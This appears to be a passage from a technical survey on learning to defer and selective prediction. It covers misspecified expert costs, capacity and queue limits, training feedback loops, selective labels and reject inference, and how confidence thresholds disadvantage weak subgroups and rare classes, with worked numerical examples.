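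*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this remedy can work against rare specialists. When a specialist and a generalist are both right and the model already favours the generalist, training raises the generalist's score and lowers the specialist's. In a synthetic test of such cases, PiCCE never chose the specialist, while the paper's own method did so with probability 0.994. Because a generalist is usually right too, a hospital could lose the benefit of the one doctor who reads a rare disease well.

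Their method gives the classifier its own softmax and estimates each expert's accuracy separately, so labels and experts no longer share a fixed total probability. On CIFAR-10 with 32 largely redundant simulated experts, the system was right on 91.9% of images, compared with 90.8% for the classifier alone and 71.2% for the shared softmax. With twenty real human annotations per image, the gap was much smaller, with the system scoring 96.2% and the other methods 94.6% to 96.0%. The large failures may therefore be partly due to simulations designed to provoke them. When the classifier and the deferral rule had separate networks, training them in one stage rather than two changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

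### When a constant stands in for the expert

These methods protect deferred cases only if the expert's loss in the objective matches the performance of the people who will decide them. A developer who lacks that information may substitute an average, which makes the penalty for deferring fixed again.

In the scan example, the model errs on 4% of the 900 common scans and 40% of the 100 rare ones, and the weaker doctors err on 45% of the rare ones. Suppose the rare scans show two diseases, with 50 scans each. The model errs on 40% of both, but the doctors err on 10% of disease A and 80% of disease B. The doctors also err on 5% of the common scans, so their error rate over all 1,000 scans is 9%.

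| Cost of deferring in the objective | Scans deferred | Errors according to the objective | Actual errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09, the doctors' average on all scans | A and B | 45 | 81 | 4.0% |
| 0.45, the doctors' average on rare scans | None | 76 | 76 | 7.6% |
| The doctors' true error rate on each disease | A | 61 | 61 | 5.9% |

The developer in the first row measured the doctors honestly, but the objective counts 9 errors on the 100 deferred scans when the doctors actually make 45. Training ends with the worst of the three policies, even though that policy has the lowest selective risk. The more careful average in the second row prevents that harm, but patients with disease A lose access to doctors who would have read their scans well.

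No other constant penalty would do better. The model is equally unreliable on the two diseases, so under any single penalty the policy either defers both or keeps both. It can defer one and keep the other only if it uses the true loss, which brings the total down to 61 errors.

### Simulated and missing answers

A developer needs the doctors' answers on scans with known diagnoses to learn their error rate on each disease. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues note in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that learning to defer normally requires a human answer for every training case, which many organisations can't supply because a model already handles part of the work. Filling the gaps with predicted answers is valid only if the organisation assigned past cases at random, which they say is rare. If a hospital had always sent its hardest scans to its best doctor, that doctor's record would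 be a poor basis for predicting how the other doctors would do on those scans.

Researchers have found ways to train with fewer human answers. Mozannar and Sontag used 5,000 human-labeled photographs to train a network that predicts when a person will err, then applied its predictions to 50,000 more. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, estimate the missing answers while training the model. They tested this by deleting answers at random from existing datasets. Random gaps are easier to handle than the ones Leitão and colleagues describe, which depend on the old system's choices.

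Sparse answers cause the most trouble in rare categories. With only a few readings of each disease, the estimate of the doctors' skill may be near 45% for both A and B. The model would then follow the policy in the second row of the table, even though its objective nominally uses the experts' own loss.

Many experiments simulate the expert. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because they found real decisions hard to obtain and evaluate. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) criticise the common simulated expert who is reliable on some classes and guesses at the rest, since human errors probably depend on the details of each case. A model trained with a simulated doctor learns when to defer to that doctor. If the simulated doctor is good at diagnosing two diseases, the model will defer cases of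 both, and a test with the same simulation will show excellent results.

### The price of a person's time

Even with the right error rates, an objective that counts only wrong answers ignores the expert's time. Minimizing it means deferring a scan to a doctor who is right 61% of the time rather than using a model that is right 60% of the time, however long the patient has to wait. This slightly lowers system risk, which doesn't include the delay or the doctor's extra work.

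Learning-to-defer objectives can include these costs. Mozannar and Sontag allow an extra cost $c(x)$ that varies by case. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as $\alpha$ times the expert's error plus a fixed $\beta$, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) sets a known cost for each expert. With an extra cost of $c$, the best rule defers only if the expert's accuracy exceeds the model's by more than $c$. When Montreuil and colleagues raised these costs from zero to their highest level in one experiment, the model's coverage rose from 77% to 94%.

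A fee can also be too high. The doctors' advantage on disease A is 30 percentage points, so any fee above 30% of the penalty for a wrong reading would leave those scans with the model. That could be reasonable if the doctors are needed elsewhere. Adding a fee to the standard surrogate losses used in training also weakens the classifier, according to earlier findings recounted by Liu and colleagues.

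### Limited capacity

The fee for deferring a case stays the same however many cases the model defers, but people can review only a limited number. Suppose the good doctors, who err on 10% of rare scans, have time for 60 of the 100. A model trained on the standard objective defers all 100, and the objective counts 10 errors. But the doctors read only 60, making 6 errors, and leave 40 unread. If the model read those 40, no patient would have to wait, and it would make 16 errors, bringing the total across rare and common scans to 58.

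With several experts, the standard rule can overload the best one. Alves and colleagues note that if one person outperforms everyone else on every case, the optimal policy sends that person every case. Under that workload, the person's error rate may no longer match the one in the objective. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient after interpreting 162 cases in a day, when the average was 50.

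It can be difficult to get the intended division of work by adjusting penalties. Nguyen and colleagues tried to hold a model to 20% coverage, the share of cases it decides alone, by adding a penalty for missing the target. Coverage was zero with a penalty weight of 1 and 100% with a weight of 50, and trying narrower ranges between those weights did not lead to successful training. They instead set upper and lower limits on each expert's share of the cases as part of training. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) also trains towards a target coverage.

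Alves and colleagues apply capacity limits after training, because staff availability changes from day to day. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely the classifier and each expert are to be right on each case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, minimising the expected cost of errors while keeping within everyone's capacity. DeCCaF needs only one expert's answer per training case.

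They tested it on synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, with a classifier and nine simulated fraud analysts. In the main setting, wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost 0.057 as much as accepting a fraudulent one. They also tried a fifth and five times that cost, each with two rates of flagging applications for review. With the lower flagging rate and the main cost, these were the results, counting each accepted fraud as 1:

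| Who decided the flagged applications | Cost of errors per 100 |
|---|---|
| The classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Classifier and analysts, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| One-against-all deferral, with overflow going to the next-best choice | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 |

DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and significantly beat one-against-all deferral in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. Its solver assigns cases using estimates of which analysts will be right, and in that setting the estimates ranked cases worse than chance. The results support planning for capacity, but the analysts were simulated, and the test gave the classifier about a tenth of the cases regardless of how well it performed.

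A daily limit still doesn't account for how long each case waits. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model a language model that passes queries to a queue of experts. Their objective adds up penalties for wrong answers, for each review and for every period that a query waits. The best policy defers a query when the expected penalty for the model's error exceeds the total penalty for deferring, including the extra waiting it causes for other queries.

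Their formula for clearing a queue shows how quickly that cost can grow. If an expert finishes a query in each period with probability $\mu$, and each waiting query costs $h$ per period, clearing $b$ queries costs $h\,b(b+1)/(2\mu)$ on average. Adding one more therefore costs $h(b+1)/\mu$, which is 21 times as much with 20 queries waiting as with none. A question might therefore go to an expert when the queue is short but get the model's answer when it is long, even if the model's confidence is the same. *Queue & AI* (2026) similarly bases the cost of a reviewer's time on how much longer each extra minute makes other tasks wait.

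In experiments with mathematical and medical questions, Saketos and colleagues found that taking the queue into account was essential for low cost when experts were slow. But they assume that experts always answer correctly, which corresponds to a decision-maker with a constant loss of zero in the theorem by Madras and colleagues. The policy therefore can't take into account which questions experts would get wrong. Most earlier work counts expert error but leaves out waiting time.

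### Reporting only the model's share

A developer can train on the full system loss and still publish a number that leaves out the deferred cases. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with human labels, the best system was right on 96.3% of photographs. Its classifier answered 52% of the photographs and was right on 99.2% of those. These figures imply that people were right on about 93% of the deferred photographs, compared with 95% of the whole collection. The deferred photographs were therefore harder than average for people too.

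Mozannar and Sontag report coverage and the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system, so readers can work this out. A company that advertised only the classifier's 99.2% would leave out nearly half the photographs. It would also overstate the method's advantage over a simpler one, which deferred whenever the expert seemed more confident than a separately trained classifier. That advantage was 3.1 percentage points on the cases the classifier handled itself, but only 1.2 for the whole system.

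Alves and colleagues also warn that a deferral system may send the most difficult cases to the most skilled analyst, whose measured performance then falls while analysts with easier cases appear to improve. They suggest periodically giving every analyst some randomly selected cases to allow a fair comparison and provide data for retraining the system.

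## How cases that are passed on stop teaching the model

A learning-to-defer objective counts every case, but the classifier may learn little from deferred cases. When a scan is deferred to a doctor, the objective records the doctor's loss, which improving the classifier cannot reduce. A category that the classifier handles badly at first can therefore enter a loop in which deferral limits what the classifier learns, and its continued poor performance justifies more deferral. A second loop can form after release, when an organisation retrains the model on records shaped by the old model's deferrals.

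### How the deferral probability weakens training

During training, the decision to defer is usually a probability and not a plain yes or no. Madras and colleagues call it $\pi$, so the expected loss on one case is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\pi)\,L^M + \pi\,L^D$$

Gradient descent changes the classifier's parameters $\theta$ and the deferral probability according to

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = (1-\pi)\,\nabla_\theta L^M, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi} = L^D - L^M$$

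The first formula implies that cases with a 90% chance of deferral change the classifier a tenth as much as they would if it answered all of them. The second implies that training raises the chance of deferral, $\pi$, wherever the classifier's loss is higher than the decision-maker's.

Suppose a classifier faces an easy region and a hard one. In both, it starts with a 40% error rate and a deferral probability $\pi$ of 0.5, and the doctor errs on 25% of cases. At full weight, one update would remove 80% of the classifier's remaining error in the easy region and 40% in the hard one. The actual weight is $1-\pi$, so each reduction is multiplied by that amount. After each update, the odds of deferral fall to a third of their previous value where the classifier errs less often than the doctor, and triple where it errs more often.

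| Update | Easy: error | Easy: $\pi$ | Hard: error | Hard: $\pi$ | Hard: error if trained at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 0.50 | 40.0% | 0.50 | 40.0% |
| 1 | 24.0% | 0.25 | 32.0% | 0.75 | 24.0% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.10 | 28.8% | 0.90 | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.04 | 27.6% | 0.96 | 8.6% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 27.3% | 0.99 | 5.2% |

In the hard region, the classifier's error rate levels off at about 27%, just above the doctor's. The error rates at the time justified each increase in deferral. But if the hard cases had kept their full weight in training, the classifier would have become more accurate than the doctor after a single update. As a result, the system ends up with an error rate of 25% instead of about 5%.

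Whether the loop develops depends on the initial deferral probability. If it had been 0.1, the classifier's error rate in the hard region would have been 17.9% after two updates, and the loop would never have developed. Real networks also share parameters across regions, so learning from easy cases may help with hard ones.

Madras and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard. Their deferral output takes the classifier's prediction as an input, so training could distort predictions to improve the decision to defer. They block the training signal through that input, which helps the classifier remain a good predictor on its own. But the factor $1-\pi$ still applies to the classifier's loss.

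Two experiments with this objective ended at opposite extremes. In the CIFAR-10 test by Mozannar and Sontag described earlier, the system never deferred. *Who Should Predict?* tested the same approach with a small three-layer network and a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. The system was right on 55.0% of images, the score that expert would get alone, so it probably learned to defer everything. The other six methods scored between 62% and 80%. The experiments differed in other ways, but both results fit a loop in which either the model or the expert gets ahead early and then takes over.

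### Keeping every case in training

Other objectives weaken the loop by continuing to train the classifier on deferred cases. Mozannar and Sontag's loss includes the term $-\log q_y$ for every case, at full weight, however likely deferral is. *Who Should Predict?* criticises this, because it penalises a classifier for failing on cases that the expert will handle anyway. Its own loss is

$$-2\log\big(q_y + \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,q_\perp\big)$$

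where $q_y$ is the probability on the true label, $q_\perp$ the probability on deferring and $m$ the expert's answer. When the expert is right, either a correct label or a deferral satisfies the loss. With $q_\perp = 0.90$ and $q_y = 0.05$, the push towards the true label is then about 360 times weaker than when the expert is wrong. The classifier still learns from the expert's mistakes but almost nothing from the expert's successes.

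*Who Should Predict?* acknowledges that such a classifier may have a high error rate on much of the data. It therefore adds an ordinary classification loss on all cases, so the classifier learns something from deferred cases too. However, the combined loss no longer guarantees finding an error-free system when one exists. If the ordinary loss has nearly all the weight, the classifier stops adapting to the expert, and the expert's accuracy on deferred cases is at its lowest.

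Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, used a similar remedy for abstention, where no expert takes the declined cases. Their network has one output for the answer, one for whether to answer, and an auxiliary output that answers every training case and has no role after training. With a target coverage of $c$, the training loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\text{selective risk} + 32\,\max(0,\,c-\text{coverage})^2\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{auxiliary loss on all cases})$$

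The selective risk weights each case by the output for answering, which corresponds to $1-\pi$. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that without the auxiliary loss, the network would settle on a subset of cases, often the wrong one, before it had learned useful basic features. They don't report an experiment without this loss, so its effect remains unmeasured.

On CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 0.32%, compared with 0.42% for a standard network that abstained when its confidence was low. In later experiments, choosing cases by the classifier's own scores worked better than using the output trained to decide when to answer, at every coverage and on every dataset. The gain therefore seems to come largely from the training producing a better classifier.

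The auxiliary output did not fully preserve the network's information about declined cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the network's internal representations and found that declined aeroplanes, ships and birds overlapped, whereas a standard network kept the classes fairly well apart. They suggest that SelectiveNet reserves its capacity for the cases it answers. The harm was small when they set a network to answer more cases than it was trained for. A network trained for 70% coverage and then set to 90% had a selective risk of 2.65%, against 2.43% for one trained for 90% and 2.89% for the standard network. This test excluded the hardest tenth of the images, where the harm might be greater.

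A penalty for deferring can also keep the classifier weak, for a reason unrelated to $\pi$. The penalty adds label smoothing, which rewards the classifier for putting some probability on wrong labels. Liu and colleagues call the result underfitting, meaning that the classifier fails to learn even its training data well. The general loss that Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* shows why this happens. It weights each output by how far its penalty falls below the largest penalty.

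When the expert is wrong and the fee is $c$, deferring has the highest loss, $1+c$. The true label then has a weight of $1+c$ and each wrong label a weight of $c$. With 100 labels and a fee of 0.1, the true label's weight is 1.1 and the 99 wrong labels' weights add up to 9.9, so on inputs that the expert always gets wrong, the best possible output gives the true label a probability of only 10%. It is still the most likely label, but a network trained on limited data may fail to pick it out. The smoothing is therefore strongest on the expert's mistakes, where the system most needs a good classifier. Researchers have removed this effect by adjusting the deferral rule after training or by changing the loss.

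### The case for specialising

A model may benefit from some of this weakness. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare two students preparing for an exam that has one question on each of ten topics and requires five answers. One studies the five easiest topics and the other studies all ten. The first will probably do better, and a small model may likewise do better by concentrating on the cases it will keep.

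Two-stage training instead fits the classifier to all cases before learning when to defer. The first stage has no deferral probability, so the loop cannot start. But the classifier can't give up accuracy where the expert is strong to gain it where the expert is weak.

Charusaie and colleagues worked out how much staging can cost when there are two labels and unlimited data. They measure a model class's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. Let $d_H$ be this dimension for the classifier and $d_R$ for the deferral rule. With the best-chosen model classes of those dimensions and the worst possible data and expert, staging adds an amount $\Delta$ to system risk, where

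$$\frac{1}{d_H+1} \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \frac{d_R}{d_H}$$

A linear classifier with nine features has a dimension of 10, so in the worst case staging adds at least 9 percentage points of error. If the classifier's dimension is 1,000 and the deferral rule's is 10, the worst case adds between 0.1 and 1 point. The argument for specialising is therefore strong for small classifiers but weakens as they grow, because a large classifier can learn the expert's cases without losing accuracy on its own. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that staged and joint training can perform alike when the first stage happens to find the classifier that joint training would.

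The results in *Who Should Predict?* fit this pattern. With the small network and the simulated expert on CIFAR-10, its joint method was right on 79.5% of images and a staged method on 62.1%. On nine tasks with real human answers, including chest X-rays and hate speech, the two methods stayed within two percentage points of each other, and the staged one was ahead on three. The simulated expert's skill had a sharp boundary that a specialised classifier could exploit, which may explain much of the larger gap on CIFAR-10.

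Specialising can still make a large difference in a particular region. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) used CAMELYON16, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes, to compare a jointly trained model with one trained separately from the human. Joint training cut the model's error rate from 29% to zero in the region with most of the human errors. The overall loss fell by only 2%, because the model gave up some accuracy elsewhere.

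Staged training can also use more data. A hospital might have 100,000 scans with known diagnoses but a particular doctor's readings for only 2,000 of them. Basic joint training uses only those 2,000, while staged training can fit the classifier to all 100,000. Charusaie and colleagues show that this can improve the guarantee on system risk if the model class contains the best possible classifier.

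A specialised model depends on its expert being available. In the earlier example where doctors had time for only 60 of the 100 rare scans, the model could read the other 40. But if it had never properly learned those diseases, it would be a poor substitute for the doctors, and its accuracy on the cases it normally answers would not reveal this.

### Outcomes that no one records

Training at full weight helps only with cases that have a known answer. When a plant-identification app shows "no match", its developers usually don't learn what the plant was, so they have no new labeled example of it for training the next version.

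*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the wider difficulty, called the selective labels problem. The data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. For example, a court can see whether defendants would return for trial only if it released them.

Lenders have long faced the same problem. Refusing a loan is a decision rather than an abstention, but it affects the data in the same way, because the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose a lender makes $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default, so it should lend when the chance of default is below one in six. Each year, 1,000 people in a new line of work apply. From a handful of early loans, the lender's model estimates that 30% of them would default, but only 10% would. The lender refuses them all and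 gives up $400,000 a year in profit. Because it gets no new repayment data from this group, retraining can't correct the estimate.

Reject inference is the lending industry's name for methods that fill in the missing outcomes. A simple version assigns refused applicants the model's predicted default rate and adds them to the training data. In this example, that would add 1,000 people with an assumed default rate of 30%. The new model would repeat the old mistake, with much more data apparently supporting it. Other versions use the outcomes of similar applicants who got loans. That works if the two groups repay at the same rate, but the lender can't check this without lending to some of the people it would refuse.

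### When the experts also supply the labels

Deferral can instead improve the training data. In a hospital, doctors answer every case the classifier defers, so the hospital gains labels where the classifier is weakest. If those answers are right, retraining on them should make the classifier better at such cases.

*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies closed pipelines, in which the people who handle deferred cases also supply the training labels, with no independent source of truth. For example, a company without suitable hiring data might ask its employees to judge the first applications and train a classifier on their decisions. The classifier gradually takes over, and the applications it is unsure about go back to the same employees.

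Their analysis involves two groups of applicants. A share $\alpha$ of the experts, more than half, always judge group 1 correctly but only guess on group 0. The other experts do the reverse. If the system starts by choosing one expert at random for each case, the accuracies are

$$\text{group 1: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\alpha), \qquad \text{group 0: } 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha, \qquad \text{gap: } \alpha-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

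With $\alpha = 0.75$, the system is right on 87.5% of cases in group 1 and 62.5% in group 0. Training then treats the system's decisions as true labels, giving more weight to experts who agree with those decisions and less to experts who disagree. Keswani and colleagues prove that the gap between the groups does not decrease after multiple such updates.

The starting accuracies help explain why. In group 1, an accurate expert agrees with the recorded label 87.5% of the time and a guessing expert 50% of the time. In group 0, the figures are 62.5% and 50%. Training relies on this gap to find the good experts, and the gap is three times as large in group 1, which already gets better decisions. Accurate experts gain influence in both groups, but more slowly in group 0, while the classifier learns from the same faulty labels.

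Keswani and colleagues propose starting with a rough idea of who is good at what. A company could match applicants to employees in the same field, and a content moderation team could match posts to moderators who know the dialect. If the poorly matched experts start with a tenth of the weight of the well-matched ones, the initial gap in the example falls from 25 percentage points to about 10.

The first test of this used artificial data and two simulated experts, each reliable on a different cluster of points. Even a weak match, with starting weights of 0.6 for the right expert and 0.4 for the wrong one, gave an accuracy of 92%, compared with 60% when there was no information about the experts. A second test used about 25,000 tweets and 40 simulated moderators, 30 of whom were worse at judging posts in African-American English. Matching just two moderators to each dialect gave an overall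 accuracy of 82%, compared with 79% for randomly chosen moderators. But accuracy was 88% on posts in African-American English and 72% on the others. The test supports matching as a way to improve accuracy, but it is poor evidence for how the moderators' bias persists, because the gap ran in the opposite direction to that bias.

### The cost of random exploration

An organisation can break the second loop by occasionally acting against its model's recommendation. The lender could give loans to a random 50 of the 1,000 applicants it would normally refuse. If the model's estimate of 30% is right, about 15 will default and the lender will lose $40,000. If the true rate is 10%, about five will default, and the lender will make $20,000 and learn that lending to the whole group would make $400,000 a year. Fewer than ten defaults would point to the lower rate, and this cut-off would give the wrong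 answer less than 5% of the time, whichever rate is true.

The lender should also count each of the 50 loans 20 times in retraining, because each represents 20 applicants. Otherwise the group will have a twentieth of its proper influence on the model, much as a high deferral probability reduces a category's influence during training. Small subgroups remain a problem, because if a tenth of the applicants are seasonal workers, the sample will include only about five.

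A hospital can often explore deferred cases without letting the model decide any of them. Whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on who reads the scan, so doctors can continue to read all the deferred scans while a random sample of those patients gets a more definitive test. This requires extra testing but doesn't add misreadings. The test results provide reliable labels for training the model, and they also reveal doctors' errors that a pipeline relying only on the doctors' answers can't detect.

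Random decisions are much harder to justify in a court, where they could mean detaining someone who should go free or releasing someone dangerous. D'Amour discusses work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who use criminal justice data to demonstrate methods that instead estimate a new system's performance from decisions people have already made.

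## Which groups and classes a confidence threshold leaves out

A confidence threshold can leave a group out even without the loops described in the previous section, in which a model learns from its own deferrals. Usually, a developer trains an ordinary model on every case and then sets one threshold for everyone. Jones and colleagues tested how this affects different groups on five datasets. As their models answered fewer cases, average accuracy rose on every dataset, but the group that started with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others, and its accuracy sometimes fell.

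### Five datasets with a misleading shortcut

Each dataset contains a feature that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from other colours, and blond hair is more common among the women. A model that predicts hair colour partly from gender can do well on average but will tend to fail on blond men. Jones and colleagues formed groups by combining the right answer with the misleading feature, so blond men are one of four groups in CelebA. The models had no access to the group labels.

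| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Rises and falls |
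| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers everything, and it is often a tiny share of the training data. CelebA has 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images, and Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795.

On MultiNLI, the threshold raised every group's accuracy but widened the gap between the two worst groups. When the model went from answering every case to answering half of them, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Jones and colleagues got similar results when they measured confidence by how much a model's output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

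The experiments used datasets on which models were already known to rely on shortcuts, and the researchers strengthened the shortcut in the X-rays by selecting training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them. The results therefore show what a threshold can do when a model has learned a bad shortcut, but not how often this happens in practice.

### How confidence goes wrong within a group

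Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if its answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, they define confidence as

$$\kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to its own answer. A confidence of 0 means a coin toss, and a confidence of 1 means that the model gives its answer a probability of 88%. With a threshold of 1, the model is right on cases with a margin of at least 1, wrong on cases with a margin of −1 or less, and silent on everything in between.

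Suppose a weak group makes up 1,000 of 10,000 cases. Margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the mean is −0.25 in the weak group and 1.5 among the rest.

| | Weak group | Everyone else | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no threshold | 40.1% | 93.3% | 88.0% |
| Coverage with a threshold of 1 | 33% | 70% | 66% |
| Right answers | 106 | 6,223 | 6,329 |
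| Wrong answers | 227 | 56 | 283 |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 31.8% | 99.1% | 95.7% |

The threshold improves the average by nearly eight points and lowers the weak group's accuracy by more than eight. To see why, compare the right and wrong answers at one level of confidence, $t$. If the mean margin is $\mu$, the normal distribution gives

$$\frac{\text{right answers at confidence } t}{\text{wrong answers at confidence } t} = e^{2\mu t}$$

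When $\mu$ is positive, this ratio grows with confidence, so dropping the least confident cases helps. The ratio shrinks as confidence rises if $\mu$ is negative, which makes the most confident answers the least reliable.

Jones and colleagues prove a more general version for symmetric margin distributions that are "left-log-concave", meaning the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. These include normal distributions, uniform distributions and symmetric mixtures of two normal distributions. For all of them, raising the threshold raises accuracy if the model is right at least half the time at full coverage, and lowers it otherwise. CelebA fits this result, because its worst group started below 50% and raising the threshold lowered its accuracy. The result doesn't cover Waterbirds or the X-rays, where the worst groups' margins had a longer tail on the side of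 confident errors. Accuracy in those groups started above 50%, rose at first and then fell.

A calibration check on the whole population can miss the problem. In the example, when the model's confidence is exactly 1, it gives its answers a probability of 88%. Overall, 88% of those answers are right, so the model looks well calibrated at this level. But only 38% are right in the weak group, compared with 95% among everyone else.

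### Exclusion and confident error

The weak group suffers two harms: the model answers a third of the group's cases, compared with 70% of everyone else's, and about two-thirds of the answers it does give the group are wrong. The reported accuracy of 95.7% hides both harms because it excludes unanswered cases and averages the group's results with everyone else's.

Either harm can occur without the other. Coverage depends only on the size of the margin, so a group with a mean margin of −1.5 would have the same coverage as the majority at every threshold, but 99% of the answers it received would be wrong. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that two groups have equal coverage at every threshold if and only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. The paper also notes that equal coverage doesn't imply equal accuracy.

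A group's selective accuracy can fall even when fewer of its members get wrong answers. The threshold cut the weak group's wrong answers from 599 to 227, and if a good doctor reads the 667 declined cases, the group as a whole may be much better off. But the model made the remaining 227 errors with high confidence, so people are less likely to check them. These errors also make up 80% of all the model's errors, compared with half before the threshold was applied.

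### A reference that ignores groups

Part of the gap between groups exists before anyone sets a threshold. To separate that part from what the threshold adds, Jones and colleagues compare each model with a "group-agnostic reference". The reference has the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real model, but they are chosen at random from all the right and wrong answers the model would give if it never abstained.

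In the example, the threshold keeps 72% of all right answers and 24% of all wrong ones. Applying those shares to the weak group gives 289 right answers and 141 wrong ones, an accuracy of 67.2%, but the group's actual accuracy is 31.8%. This reference shows how heavily the threshold's benefits favor the groups that need them least, though it couldn't be used as a real system because it requires knowing which answers are right. On all five datasets, the worst group did substantially worse than the reference.

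A group can fall behind the reference even if its own accuracy improves. If the weak group's mean margin were 0.5, the threshold would raise its accuracy from 69.1% to 82.2%, but the reference would reach 92.3%. A threshold first declines borderline cases, those with margins near zero. To keep up with the reference, the weak group's rate of borderline cases must exceed the others' by at least as large a factor as its error rate does. Here its error rate is 4.6 times the others', but its rate of borderline cases is only 2.7 times theirs. Jones and colleagues prove that when two groups' margins have the same log-concave shape but one group's are shifted lower, the threshold never beats the reference for the weaker group.

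### Rare classes under Chow's rule

In those experiments, the models were overconfident because they had learned a shortcut. Rare classes can fare badly even when the model's probabilities are exactly right, because Chow's rule weights every case equally and a rare class has few cases.

Suppose 950 patients have a common disease and 50 have a rare one. A blood marker averages 0 in the common disease and 3 in the rare one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A model calculates each patient's probabilities from these figures and answers only when one disease has a probability of at least 90%. Because the common disease is 19 times as frequent, the model still answers "common" when a reading is twice as likely under the rare disease. It answers "rare" only when a reading is at least 171 times as likely under the rare disease.

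The table compares this policy with one chosen to minimise balanced error, which is the average of the two classes' error rates on answered cases. Both policies decline about 61 patients.

| | Chow's rule | Lowest balanced error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of common cases declined | 4% | 6% |
| Share of rare cases declined | 48% | 10% |
| Accuracy on answered common cases | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| Accuracy on answered rare cases | 79.7% | 94.2% |
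| Balanced error | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 patients | 6 | 26 |

Chow's rule makes the fewest errors, as intended. The balanced policy makes 20 more, nearly all of them diagnoses of the rare disease in people who have the common one. But 43 of the 50 patients with the rare disease get the right diagnosis, compared with 21 under Chow's rule. Which policy is better depends on how much worse it is to miss the rare disease than to diagnose it in someone who doesn't have it.

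Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, worked out the best rule for balanced error with any number of classes. Let $\eta_y$ be the probability of class $y$, and let $[y]$ be its group, such as the common or the rare classes. The model picks the class with the largest $\eta_y/\alpha_{[y]}$ and declines when

$$\max_y \frac{\eta_y}{\alpha_{[y]}} \;<\; \sum_{y'}\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_{[y']}}-\mu_{[y']}\Big)\,\eta_{y'} \;-\; c$$

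Here $c$ is the penalty for declining, and $\alpha_k$ is proportional to the share of all cases that belong to group $k$ and get an answer. The fewer cases the model answers in a group, the more weight each probability in that group receives. The numbers $\mu_k$ adjust the rule so that each group's coverage matches its $\alpha_k$. The threshold depends on all the probabilities for the case, whereas the threshold in Chow's rule is fixed. With two classes, each in its own group, the rule reduces to a separate threshold for each class.

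Researchers first proposed separate thresholds for a different reason. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues recommended them because Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are wrong. In the blood-marker example, the rare class is still at a disadvantage even though the probabilities are perfect.

Narasimhan and colleagues apply the new rule to an ordinarily trained model, changing only how they use its probabilities. They alternate between applying the rule and updating $\alpha$ from the resulting coverage. They tested this on three image collections in which a few classes have many examples and many classes have few, treating classes with 20 or fewer training images as rare. The scores below are areas under the curve of balanced error against the share of cases declined, so lower is better.

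| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.509 | 0.409 | 0.131 |
| Mozannar and Sontag's loss with a fixed cost | 0.483 | 0.526 | 0.200 |
| Chow's rule after training for the worst group | 0.325 | 0.197 | 0.110 |
| New rule for balanced error | 0.292 | 0.205 | 0.108 |

Learning when to decline did not solve the problem, since Mozannar and Sontag's loss did worse than Chow's rule on two of the three datasets. The new rule halved the score on ImageNet. But Chow's rule did about as well as the new rule on two datasets when training had already emphasised the weaker group, so the form of the rule may matter less than correcting the imbalance at some stage. As expected, Chow's rule kept the lowest ordinary error.

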